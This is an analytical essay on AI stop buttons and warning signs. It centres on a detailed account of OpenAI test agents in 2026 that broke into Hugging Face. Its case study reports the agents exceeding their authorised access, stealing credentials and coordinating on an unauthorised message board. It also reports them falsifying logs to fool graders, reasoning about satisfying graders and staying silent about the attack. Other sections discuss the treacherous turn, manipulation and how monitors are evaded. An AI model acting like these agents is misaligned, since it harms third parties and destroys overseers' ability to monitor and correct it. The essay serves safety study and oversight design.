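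Agents often break rules for mundane reasons. In May 2026, OpenAI accidentally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on online documents when the agent had no internet access. The agent tried to get the documents by attacking an internal server, and failed. It was only trying to fill in a spreadsheet, but the agents that later broke into Hugging Face were also only trying to complete their tasks. An overseer who treated every breach with an innocent motive as a false alarm would have excused theirs too. A crude stop should depend on whether the behaviour could do harm if it continued, which an overseer can settle in advance with a well-chosen rule.

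A clever AI is likely to find a gap in the rules, because whoever writes them has to think of the routes to harm beforehand. *AGI Ruin* argues that a powerful AI will search through options that people never consider. A rule about internet connections doesn't cover an AI that persuades a staff member to carry a file out of the building. Broad rules, such as a ban on contact with anyone outside the project, cover more routes but also forbid more useful work.

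The overseer can also ask the AI to explain what it is doing, and stop it if it gives no answer she can check. This sign becomes less reliable as the AI gets smarter. An honest AI may cause a false alarm because its reasons depend on ideas that people don't have, and a dishonest one can make up a convincing answer. She can partly make up for this by also stopping any AI that tampers with its records. OpenAI found that models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs so that automated graders would not notice them cheating. In the cases it observed, the attempts did not affect the logs that its graders and monitors saw.

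The models also wrote plainly about what they were doing. Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and OpenAI could read it. During the July intrusion, one agent wrote that it was "attacking third-party HF [Hugging Face] using leaked token". A reader needs no training in cybersecurity to find that alarming. Other agents and models may not write so plainly about their actions. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research by Anthropic and others in which the chain of thought did not always reflect a model's real motives. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune that the company had designed its training to make such lying less likely.

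Damage and complaints are hard for an AI to suppress because they happen out in the world, but they arrive late. Broken rules and strange reasoning can appear early, but the overseer usually learns of them from logs and written text, which a capable AI may be able to influence.

### Honest mistakes and concealment

Critics can accept all of this and still doubt that the signs would help with a superhuman AI. A capable system could predict what would alarm its overseers. If it were trying to carry on, it would avoid doing those things and cause harm in other ways.

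This objection assumes that the AI wants to mislead its overseers. Consider an AI that manages a hospital's drug supply and wrongly believes that a certain dose is safe. When patients fall ill, the AI has no reason to hide it. It leaves the records alone, answers questions truthfully, stops when told to and may report the problem itself. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), an introduction to monitoring AI systems, separates mistakes from unauthorised actions and from unsanctioned strategies. Overseers with little understanding have their best chance with mistakes, because the AI isn't working against them.

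An AI that conceals its actions violates one of the conditions Soares and colleagues set for corrigibility, that it not manipulate or deceive its programmers. So if the warning signs are missing because the AI removed them, its developers have failed to make it corrigible. That failure is a serious danger, but it doesn't show that corrigibility would be worthless if they succeeded. The case for a crude stop is therefore strongest when the AI is honest but mistaken. Overseers may not know whether their AI is honest, and it may be honest about most things and deceptive about a few.

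Some harmful influence is also hard to place on either side of this line. *Unconditional corrigibility is dangerous*, a LessWrong post, describes an AI that follows every order but selects what its overseer hears, and so shapes the orders. From outside, everything looks normal. The post calls this AI perfectly corrigible, but by the definition of Soares and colleagues it is not corrigible, because it manipulates its overseer.

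Zhu had raised a harder version of the problem in 2018. People who are honestly trying to help often influence each other without realising it, and Zhu doubted that any natural boundary separates this from manipulation. One commenter on the essay imagined asking an AI for help surviving and being converted to a religion because a church would provide a support group. An overseer watching for manipulation might see only religious education. The AI could do this without lying or hiding anything, and still change what the person believes and perhaps what they would count as a reason to stop it. Another commenter replied that corrigibility is supposed to rule out exactly this kind of AI, one that optimises its behaviour to have some effect on people. Even if that definition is right, it doesn't give the overseer a sign to look for.

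### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes the most dangerous form of concealment, which he called the treacherous turn. An AI with bad goals behaves well while it is weak, because people would otherwise shut it down or retrain it. It may behave even better as it grows more capable and better understands what they want to see. Once it is too strong for anyone to stop, it starts to pursue its real goals. The overseers see nothing alarming until it is too late to use the button. Its long record of good behaviour reassures them, but a trustworthy AI would have produced the same record.

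To keep this up, the AI has to avoid giving itself away when people test it, which is easier if it can recognise a test. Current models already reason about how developers test them. OpenAI found that agents in its July test often reasoned about how to satisfy the grading system.

A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 2% of AI systems are dangerous, and that a test exposes 90% of the dangerous ones if they don't realise it is a test. A system that passes then has only a 0.2% chance of being dangerous. Now suppose that dangerous systems recognise the test 95% of the time and always behave well when they do. The test then exposes only 4.5% of them, and a system that passes still has a 1.9% chance of being dangerous, barely below the original 2%.

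A model that recognises a test may still act as it would have otherwise, so recognising a test does not make it dangerous. A model that suspects a test nearly all the time may also suspect one when it is doing real work. If it had bad intentions, it would then have a reason to keep behaving well, at least until it learned to tell tests from real work.

Researchers disagree about how likely training is to produce an AI that waits like this. Zhu, in *All of zhukeepa's Comments + Replies*, a page of forum comments, suspects that developers are much more likely to end up with an AI that seems corrigible until it can turn on them than with one that is actually corrigible. Zhu thinks things may be fine if overseers can reliably detect uncooperative thinking inside the system, but sees little hope if they only read the justifications it gives. Paul Christiano replied that developers can make the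 search for trouble easier than it first appears. They could look for any input that makes the AI think something even slightly suspicious, without having to find a situation in which it does something terrible. They could also change its internal state directly and watch the result, or look for conditions in which it fails to shut down a malicious scheme it has already started.

Only specialists could run tests like these, but other people could act on some of the results. An overseer doesn't have to understand neural networks to know what it means if an AI started a malicious scheme and failed to shut it down. Experts can therefore turn an obscure fact about an AI into an obvious warning sign, but the overseer has to trust them, and they have to be able to read the AI's thinking.

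Misbehaving AI is becoming harder to catch through monitoring. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) draws on AISI's tests of leading models before release and finds that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehavior are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra performs better than earlier models but is also better at avoiding monitoring.

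Overseers could make warning signs less reliable by how they respond to them. If developers retrain an AI whenever it does something alarming, they may teach it to avoid harm altogether or only where they can see it. Either would reduce the number of alarms, so developers should take a fall in alarms as a good sign only if they have separate evidence that harm has fallen too, such as the results of a test never used in training.

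For now, AI agents leave flagrant signs. The agents that broke into Hugging Face wrote openly about what they were doing, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers, although they did try to fool automated graders. A treacherous turn requires an AI to suppress all such signs for a long time and to judge correctly when it is strong enough to win. An AI that is slightly too weak or too impatient would give its overseers a warning. Overseers therefore have a real chance of catching early and clumsy attempts, but little protection against an AI that can wait.

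### Slow harms that never cause alarm

Some harms produce no alarming moment, even when nobody hides anything. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that people could lose control of their societies without any AI disobeying an order or trying to seize power. Economies and governments have served people's interests partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does these jobs better and more cheaply, institutions will need people less, and people will have less influence over them. Each replacement may make sense by itself, because a company that refuses to automate may lose to a competitor that automates.

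None of the five signs fits the loss of human influence to AI well. A complaint from someone who has lost a job to AI may be accurate, but an overseer can't tell from it that society is passing a dangerous point. The AI systems break no rules, and they can account for every action. Stopping one of them would make little difference, because the loss of influence comes from thousands of systems and from people's decisions to use them.

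Zhu's essay tells a similar story on a larger scale. A corrigible AI saves the world from disaster, cures diseases and ends hunger. People gradually move into a virtual world where the AI gives them everything they ask for, and eventually choose to spend eternity in bliss. The last moral philosopher on Earth notices that wild animals are suffering and asks the AI to tell the others. It refuses because they would disapprove of being interrupted. The AI does what people want at every step, and the only person who still wants to object has almost no say over how it uses its resources.

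Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to *Gradual Disempowerment* that he doubted such a failure would happen if developers could reliably align each AI with its user's intentions at little extra cost. He argued that people could then ask their own AI systems to warn them if they were losing influence and to help them keep it. One commenter on Zhu's essay asked why people with more time, knowledge and intelligence than anyone has today would make so much worse decisions, and pointed out that one could tell the same story about a civilisation that never built AI.

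Greenblatt's reply may well be right, but it relies on much more than a crude stop, because it needs AI advisers that understand what is happening and tell the truth about it. The other commenter's point also offers little help to an overseer with a button, because if a civilisation can drift into a bad future with or without AI, the button addresses only part of the danger.

Irreversibility is one warning sign that might catch some slow harms. In the discussion with Zhu, Christiano argued that it takes little philosophical skill to notice that a permanently binding agreement is a big deal, even if working out which agreements are good would take extraordinary sophistication. He was talking about an AI's judgement, but people could use the same test. An overseer could require the AI to pause before any step that nobody could undo, such as handing over legal authority permanently. This would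 catch the moment in Zhu's story when people choose eternal bliss. It would not catch a long series of small steps that people could each reverse in principle but never do in practice. To catch those, the overseer would need reviews at fixed dates and a record of how things stood at the last review, so that she could compare the present with five years ago instead of last week.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

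Overseers can choose warning signs and decide how to respond to them before anything goes wrong, while they can think calmly and consult people who know more. The person on duty then only needs to recognise the sign, because someone else has already judged which events are dangerous enough to justify a stop.

OpenAI adopted its 30-minute rule after the July incident. Its monitors look for signs such as deception, sabotage and attempts to get round security, and the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying detection. The most severe alerts, including those about breaches of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

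Under an ordinary procedure, an overseer stops the AI only once convinced that it is dangerous, so a confused overseer lets it keep running. OpenAI's default is instead to pause the AI when the overseer is confused.

The default also requires staff to show that a severe alert is false if they want to keep a test running. On 27 June, before the new procedure existed, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious network activity. Staff traced it to test agents that were using a server as a message board and as a route into the network, but the response team on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. They understood much of what was happening but misjudged how much it mattered. Under the new default, if the alert had counted as severe, they should have paused the test, because their own investigation had confirmed the alert.

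Thirty minutes may still be too long. On 11 July, the agents uploaded a specially built file to Hugging Face, made its servers reveal secret credentials and posted these on their message board, all within 29 minutes. Under the new procedure, the activity could continue for an hour after the monitor detected it if OpenAI's staff used all the time allowed for notification and decision. OpenAI is working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody answered a severe alert, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe problems. Automatic shutdowns would be faster but would remove the chance for a person to spot an obvious false alarm.

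Even with a default, someone has to decide which alerts are severe, and OpenAI is still developing a framework for this. Its planned triggers include attempts to cross a security boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, both of which break fixed rules. Staff also have to decide what counts as conclusive evidence of a false alarm. If pauses take up a lot of time and most alerts turn out to be false, staff may start to accept weaker evidence. OpenAI plans to define who can pause an activity and who can approve a restart, which might help, particularly if the people who lose time from a pause don't make the decision.

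An AI that studied a published list of stopping rules might also work around them by staying just inside each one. During the July test, some agents found the published code for the test's grading system and planned their actions around what they thought it would check. OpenAI was using a different version, so the agents spent days trying to satisfy a requirement that did not apply to them. Overseers could keep some of the rules secret or add random inspections, but outsiders would then find it harder to check whether the rules were any good.

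The default also can't help where no monitor is running. OpenAI had monitors for agents' reasoning before July, but it wasn't running them on this test. It now estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That would have been early enough for a crude stop to prevent the break-in. The monitors may give less warning of future incidents, though, because OpenAI's investigators used hindsight to make them better at recognising this particular kind of misbehaviour.

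## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face in 2026: a stop that worked but came late

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is an unusually well-documented case of people who could stop a group of AI agents but did not understand what the agents were doing. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to break into software, to find out how dangerous its models could be. It had left off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking because they would have hidden the models' full ability. Most of the agents involved in the break-in ran on an unreleased research model, and a few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI's staff could end the test at any time, but they did so only after the break-in was over.

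### Five signs and what people did about them

The table shows what people could see, what they decided, and how long it then took before OpenAI began to stop the test, at 17:37 UTC on 19 July. The dates come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date | Sign | Decision | Time until the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and some forbidden internet access | No halt reported | Nearly 8 weeks |
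| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning of the internal network | On-call staff advised that a halt was unnecessary | 22 days |
| 4–5 July | A server failed, and staff found that someone had taken control of it | Staff paused some tests, rebuilt the server and restarted | 14 days |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that AI agents had broken in | OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected | 3 days |
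| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual activity involving internal credentials | Staff began to stop the test | 5 hours 34 minutes |

The message board began on 12 May, during a training run, when an agent that needed a missing file left a note on an internal server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents came across such notes and began to leave their own. OpenAI meant these agents to work alone, so a person could tell that something was wrong without understanding the messages.

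The staff who responded on 27 June may have thought little of the board because the agents were being tested on hacking skill, and scanning a network could look like part of the test.

After the outage, staff found an unauthorised user account and evidence that someone had gained full control of the server. They took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, closed the flaw they knew about and had a rebuilt server running early on 6 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI also paused a number of tests while staff investigated. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Staff therefore did use a kind of stop in early July, but they used it to repair a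 server, and they restarted the tests on 7 July after the repair.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes the May and June events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Different people had seen different parts of the problem. One team knew about the message board and the internet access in May, the June responders knew about the board and the scanning, and the July responders knew they had lost control of a server. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or how much the communication mattered.

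### The break-in and the halt

The agents regained internet access just after midnight on 8 July and had a new message board by that afternoon. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, Hugging Face's records show the agents' first action against the company at 02:28 on 9 July and their last at 14:14 on 13 July, after its security team cut their network access. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents used the board in this period and about 700 of them joined the attack.

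Hugging Face shut the agents out without knowing what they were, and it still did not know which model was behind them when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. It had noticed the break-in because its own AI tools connected several suspicious signals. The agents' last action came about two and a half days after they first stole its secrets. OpenAI, which had access to the agents' written reasoning, began to halt them eight and a half days after that first theft.

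On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer. Two days later, a security alert about its own systems led its staff to the ExploitGym test. They began stopping the runs before they had evidence of a link to Hugging Face. On 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen credentials they had found, and learned that it had already done so because of the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this a favourite detail. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, stresses that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened.

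The halt on 19 July is a fair example of the kind of crude stop that its defenders have in mind. Staff saw an alarming sign and stopped the test without knowing the worst of what the agents had done. Stopping it still took them more than five and a half hours, partly because they had to connect the alert with this test. During that time, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of its security tool, and gained administrator access to a cluster of its machines.

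After first halting the test, OpenAI took ten days to shut down the last version from the research model's family that it has reported. On 20 July it blocked anyone from launching the test again. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work using the model's family, and on 25 July OpenAI ended all training and running of the model and of models derived from it. On 29 July staff found one more version from the same family, which had seen little use, and shut that down too.

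### How fast the avoidable harm ran out

At 16:07 on 11 July, the agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face machine. In under 13 hours, they had administrator access across several clusters. Hugging Face ended the break-in six days before OpenAI pressed the button, so the avoidable harm S for Hugging Face was already zero by then. Any remaining benefit from the stop went to OpenAI's own systems and to anyone the agents might have attacked next.

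To see how much the delay matters, suppose a break-in does 1,000 units of harm, spread evenly over 13 hours. An overseer who halts the agents after one hour prevents about 920 units. One who takes 5 hours and 34 minutes, as OpenAI did on 19 July, prevents about 570. The weak judge in the earlier example needs S to be at least 245 to break even, which means acting within about 9.8 hours. The overseer who responds only to flagrant signs has about 12.8 hours. After 13 hours neither button can prevent any harm, but false alarms still cause losses with both.

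Real harm does not accumulate so evenly. If OpenAI had received an alert at the first command and reacted as quickly as it did on 19 July, it would have halted the agents at 21:41. By then the agents had taken credentials for Hugging Face's cloud services, code and private network, but they did not gain administrator access to a whole cluster until around midnight. Hugging Face would still have had to replace many passwords and keys, but it would probably have avoided the most serious losses.

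The right to stop an AI belongs, in practice, to whoever is on duty. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on weekends, and so did most of the break-in. Hugging Face has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes "any day of the week".

The attack also seems to have been partly stopped by accident. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board ended at the same moment, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them, but they do not know what it was. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, partly because of this loss and partly because the agents had not found what they were looking for. The remaining agents still collected more credentials that afternoon and copied some of the company's source code in the early hours of 13 July.

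### Whether an earlier halt would have prevented it

If OpenAI had kept its cybersecurity tests switched off after the outage, this break-in would almost certainly not have happened. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from runs that began on or after 7 July, and those runs would not have started.

It is less clear that a longer pause would have helped. In early July, staff paused some tests, closed the flaw they knew about and restarted the tests, and the agents were back on the internet within about a day. If staff had paused for another week and then made the same repair, the break-in would probably have happened a week later.

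The agents' habits also came from training, so repairing a server would not remove them. OpenAI later found that agents increasingly probed their surroundings during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. Serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, also rose sharply during that run.

A pause would have been worth more if staff had used it to change how they restarted the test. OpenAI had not been running its reasoning monitors on the test, and requiring them before it resumed would have given staff a much better chance of seeing the attack develop. Staff could have imposed that condition without understanding the message board, as long as they accepted that they did not yet understand what had happened to the server.

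A halt in late May might have prevented even more harm. Willison dates the start of training for a new "highly persistent" model to 11 June, about two weeks after an OpenAI team saw the message board. The new model could benefit from messages that earlier models had left there. If OpenAI had first cleared the board and blocked internet access, the model might not have picked up the habit, though it might also have discovered it for itself. But in late May the team had seen only an agent using the board and some forbidden internet access, which was much weaker evidence than a server takeover. Halting at the earliest sign could have prevented the most harm, but it would also have carried the greatest risk of being unnecessary.

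### How many needless halts it would have taken

All of these signs look important now because a break-in followed. To judge whether OpenAI should have halted its tests after the outage, we would need to know how many similar outages and alerts had harmless causes. OpenAI has not published that number. People also seldom write long reports about false alarms, such as those caused by a faulty server.

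We can still work out how many needless halts would be acceptable. Suppose that each halt loses two days of testing, roughly as many as the early-July pause did, and that a break-in does as much damage as losing 40 days. By the rule given earlier, OpenAI should halt its tests if the chance of a break-in is above 2 / (40 + 2), or about one in 21. It could then accept up to 20 needless halts for each break-in it prevented. The 40-day figure is invented, but the long disruption to OpenAI's training that followed suggests that the actual damage was not small.

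The answer also depends on what counts as a similar anomaly. Servers fail for many ordinary reasons, so halting after every outage would be wasteful. Halting whenever an agent cheats might be worse, because OpenAI describes cheating as a constant problem in training, and most of it is things like looking up answers on public websites. Staff should find much less often that test agents have taken control of a server outside their test environment. A rule requiring a halt in that case would have applied on 5 July, as soon as staff traced the takeover to the agents.

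Some evidence suggests that a narrow rule would not have caused many halts. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) reported a small number of cases in which its models had used exposed credentials to get into outside accounts, a few of them during other tests. It had found nothing else as serious as the attack on Hugging Face. But the review looked for what agents had actually done, so it does not show how many false alarms there would have been.

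In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, Axios reports. One well-documented incident and a few brief disclosures are not enough to estimate a hit rate or a false-alarm rate. According to The Decoder, METR says independent researchers would need access to training data to find out how often similar incidents happened during training.

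Because safeguards were missing, the case is also a poor guide to how ordinary products behave. OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, and found that the tendency to break into surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold. A customer's agent is therefore much less likely to do this, but developers will keep running tests without safeguards because they need to know what their models can do.

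### Whether monitoring would have caught it

OpenAI accepts that it could have acted sooner. It wrote in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the summary it published the same day, it wrote "should" instead of "could".

OpenAI estimates that its newer monitoring would have warned staff more than a day before the breach. If staff had then taken as long to act as they did on 19 July, they would have halted the test more than 18 hours before the breach. But the staff who received an alert on 27 June let the test continue, so an earlier warning would have helped only if staff had responded differently than they did that day. OpenAI later adopted a 30-minute default to change how staff respond.

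Wijk and colleagues provide some support for OpenAI's estimate. They examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and found that agents often wrote that they were going beyond their task. One noted that its user had authorised an attack on the test's target but not on Hugging Face. The agents seldom wrote about hiding anything from people. A monitor that read their reasoning could therefore have found many statements that they were exceeding their task.

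A monitor that relied only on the record of the agents' actions might have had more trouble. At least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with those records, and about 7% managed to falsify some entries. All the falsified entries that the investigators found were small experiments aimed at the test's automatic scorer, but the same techniques could help an agent that wanted to deceive people.

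Hundreds of OpenAI's agents knew about the attack. Some refused to join in, and a few considered telling a human, but the investigators found none that did. OpenAI learned nothing from them until its staff read the records. A corrigible AI, as Soares and colleagues define it, would at least tell its programmers that a safety measure had broken.

The investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its response to the incident, so Wijk and colleagues did not test OpenAI's claim that newer monitoring would have given a day's warning. The claim is plausible given how openly the agents wrote, but it rests on OpenAI's word.

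### Ignorance that an investigation could cure

The argument that a stop button is worthless concerns overseers who cannot understand a superhuman AI. OpenAI's staff could have understood what their agents were doing, but each had seen only part of it and they had not read the agents' reasoning. Hugging Face used AI tools to reconstruct the attack in hours, and Wijk and colleagues reached a detailed account after six days at OpenAI's offices. The incident therefore supports the claim that overseers can learn what they need to know during a pause, but only for agents whose plans people can still follow.

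The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, often in a compressed shorthand that the investigators struggled to interpret without context. The investigators say they could not have done the work in the time available without AI help. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran some of the attacking agents. It made errors that they took some time to notice, and it tended to adopt the agents' point of view. They found no case of it lying to them but could not rule it out.

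One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". If later agents work as hard to fool their overseers as these did to fool a scorer, staff may never see signs as obvious as the ones OpenAI's staff saw in May, June and early July.

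## What the time gained by a stop is worth

In the worked example so far, every stop has been final. When the weak judge stops a harmless course of action, she loses all 30 units of benefit. If she can restart the AI after an investigation, she may recover some of that benefit, provided she learns something from the investigation and loses little by waiting. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1970s, first in decisions about forests and later in decisions about factories.

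### Where the idea of option value comes from

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis goes wrong when a decision can't be reversed and people will know more later. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) both made this point. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. A planner who doesn't know how much people will value the trees in future might compare the road's benefits with the average of the possible values. Henry proved that planners who do this make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk, because they reason as if they would never learn more about the forest.

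Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the argument with a tract of land that a planner can preserve or develop in each of two periods. Nobody can undo development. B₁ is the benefit in the first period and B₂ the benefit in the second, which depends on some unknown fact θ. Everyone learns θ before the second period starts. A planner who preserves the land now can then expect

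B₁(preserve) + E[max{B₂(preserve, θ), B₂(develop, θ)}]

because she will pick the better use once she knows θ. If she forgets that she is going to learn θ, she credits preservation with only

B₁(preserve) + max{E[B₂(preserve, θ)], E[B₂(develop, θ)]}

Choosing after learning the facts is, on average, at least as good as choosing before. Economists call the difference in average value quasi-option value, or often just option value.

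The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives a numerical example of a similar case. Keeping a forest is worth 320 in total if it turns out to be very valuable and 60 if it turns out to be ordinary. Clearing it in the second period is worth 140 either way. If the two outcomes are equally likely, a planner who decides today to keep the forest forever gets 190 on average. One who keeps it for now and decides later gets 320 or 140, which averages 230, so being able to choose later is worth 40.

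Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the same reasoning to business investment, most fully in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. Pindyck's earlier paper *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) describes a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 now, but next year the price will move permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal chances. At 10% interest, building the factory today is worth $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, so the flexibility to wait is worth $86. If the factory cost less than $642, building today would be better, because the firm would lose more revenue by waiting than it would gain from knowing the price.

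For an overseer with a stop button, letting a harmful course run to the end is like clearing the forest, and pausing it is like leaving the trees for another year. The pause has option value only if continuing could do something that nobody can undo and the delay is tolerable. The overseer must also learn something during the pause that could change her decision. Fisher gives this as the only reason an option to postpone has value.

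Waiting can also have irreversible effects. The OECD chapter gives the example of climate policy, where a government that waits for better science avoids spending money it can't recover but lets the planet warm in the meantime. A halted AI project may likewise finish too late to help, for instance if it was designing a vaccine during an epidemic.

### A pause after the weak judge's alarm

Suppose that of 10,000 courses of action, 200 are harmful and 9,800 are harmless. The weak judge stops 30% of the harmful ones (60) and 5% of the harmless ones (490). So 60 of her 550 stops are justified, and the probability that an action is harmful rises from 2% to about 10.9% once she has stopped it.

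If she lets the course continue after her alarm, the expected result is

0.109 × (−500) + 0.891 × 30 = −27.8

If she shuts it down for good, the result is 0. Now suppose that she can pause it instead, that the pause costs 3 units, and that an investigation has a 50% chance of revealing whether the course is harmful. If investigators find it harmless, she restarts it and gets the 30 units. If they find it harmful or can't tell, she shuts it down. The pause is then worth

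0.5 × 0.891 × 30 − 3 = 10.4

*What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) separates two quantities that economists had sometimes treated as the same. The environmental economists' option value, here 13.4, measures what learning is worth to someone who has already decided to wait. Dixit and Pindyck's option value, here 10.4, measures how much better waiting is than the best choice available without waiting. An overseer deciding whether to pause should use the lower figure, because it accounts for what is lost by pausing.

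Alarms occur in 5.5% of all courses, so the pause adds 0.055 × 10.4, or about 0.57, to the button's value, raising it from 1.53 to 2.10. Its residual value rises from 15% to 21%. The next table shows the results under other assumptions about the investigation.

| Result of the investigations | Value of a pause after an alarm | Value of the button |
|---|---|---|
| No pause, permanent shutdown | 0 | 1.53 |
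| All reveal the truth | 23.7 | 2.84 |
| Half reveal the truth | 10.4 | 2.10 |
| One in ten reveals the truth | −0.3 | 1.51 |
| None reveals the truth | −3 | 1.37 |
| Half reveal the truth, and staff restart the AI after the rest | −3.5 | 1.34 |

The pause is better than permanent shutdown only if the chance of learning the truth is above 3 / 26.7, or about 11%. This threshold is low because the loss from the pause is small compared with the benefits it might recover.

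A pause after an alarm can't prevent more harm than a permanent shutdown would. Its only advantage is that an overseer can restart harmless courses she stopped by mistake. The overseer who acts only on flagrant warning signs makes few such mistakes, and about two thirds of her alarms are justified, so a pause raises the value of her button only from 0.97 to 0.98.

Both overseers could gain more by pressing the button more readily. Without a pause, pressing was worthwhile only when the chance of harm was above 5.7%. A pause loses 3 units, but with a 50% chance of revealing the truth it saves an average of 0.5 × 500 units for each harmful course, so it is worthwhile whenever the chance of harm is above 1.2%. Every course in the example has a 2% chance of harm before anyone raises an alarm. Even an overseer who cannot tell harmful courses from harmless ones could therefore pause each course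 once, at a fixed point, and let it continue unless the investigators found it harmful. Her button would be worth 0.5 × 0.02 × 500 − 3 = 2 units, a fifth of its value to a perfect judge.

That result holds only under the favourable assumptions that the pause comes while 500 units of harm are still avoidable and that the investigation reveals the truth more than 30% of the time. But the result greatly weakens the objection that a poor judge can't use a stop button. If she can call in people or tools with better judgment, she only has to stop things long enough for them to investigate.

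### Who or what could supply the learning

An overseer who understands little could bring in outside experts, and it helps if they are there before anything goes wrong. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic, the company he runs, has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly an employee's access. Such evaluators would not have to spend the first days of a pause learning how the company works.

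When a system is far beyond human understanding, experts lose much of their advantage over the overseer. They could still settle simple questions of fact, such as whether the AI used a forbidden password or contacted anyone outside the company. Experts can use such facts to show that a course is harmful, but can't easily rule out harm with them. Suppose the experts never clear a course and expose only some of the harmful ones, and the overseer restarts the AI whenever they find nothing. In the worked example, pausing is then better than permanent shutdown only if the experts expose more than about 57% of the harmful courses that reach them. They might manage that with an AI that makes honest mistakes, but this is much harder to believe if the AI is hiding something.

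Records of what the AI did are useful because people can study them while the AI is off, or keep them until someone has better tools for reading them. Records of effects, such as payments and new accounts, should stay readable however clever the AI is, but people may not be able to understand the reasons for those effects. A superhuman AI could leave a complete and truthful record that no person could follow. It could also falsify the record, as some of OpenAI's agents learned to do, unless the developers store it where the AI can't change it.

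Other AI systems could read those records much faster than people. One did so in the investigation of the July break-in, though it made some errors. But a helper might have to be nearly as capable as a superhuman AI to follow its plans, and then the overseer would have the same doubts about the helper. If both AIs came from the same developer, they might share a fault. The overseer can reduce the problem by asking the helper for evidence that people can check, such as the log entry where a payment left the company or a short experiment that makes the AI fail again. She should give much less weight to a general assurance that the AI is safe.

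Investigators could also restart the AI slowly, with less access and smaller tasks. Economists disagree about how much a regulator can learn about a technology without people using it. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) assumes that society learns about the risks as time passes, and concludes that adoption should be gradual. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) calls this "lab learning" and considers the opposite case, where harms are discovered only when people use the technology, so nothing is learned about them during a delay.

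An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. A system brings 1 unit of benefit in each of two periods, but there is a 40% chance that it also does 3 units of damage in each. Using it for one period loses 0.2 units on average. If a period of full use always reveals the damage, regulators can withdraw the system when it proves harmful and otherwise use it for a second period. The 60% chance of gaining another unit adds 0.6 on average, so trying the system is worth 0.4 units overall, despite the expected loss in the first period.

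Gans finds that the case for rapid adoption is weaker when adoption is irreversible, because regulators are then stuck with whatever damage they discover. The stop button is meant for that situation. An overseer can still get some of the benefit of learning by use if she restarts the AI on work whose results she can undo, and lets it go further only when nothing has gone wrong. This works for a superhuman system with an unintended flaw that shows up in small tasks, but not for one planning a treacherous turn, because it would do the small tasks well.

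### Rivals, lasting ignorance and the pressure to restart

Even a pause that teaches something may cost too much if competitors carry on. Pindyck makes the same point about firms, which can't wait long if a rival is about to enter a market with room for only one. In the example, a pause with a 50% chance of success remains better than permanent shutdown until it costs 13.4 units, more than four times the assumed cost. A company should seldom lose that much by halting one test for a few days, but it might if it halted all its research for months.

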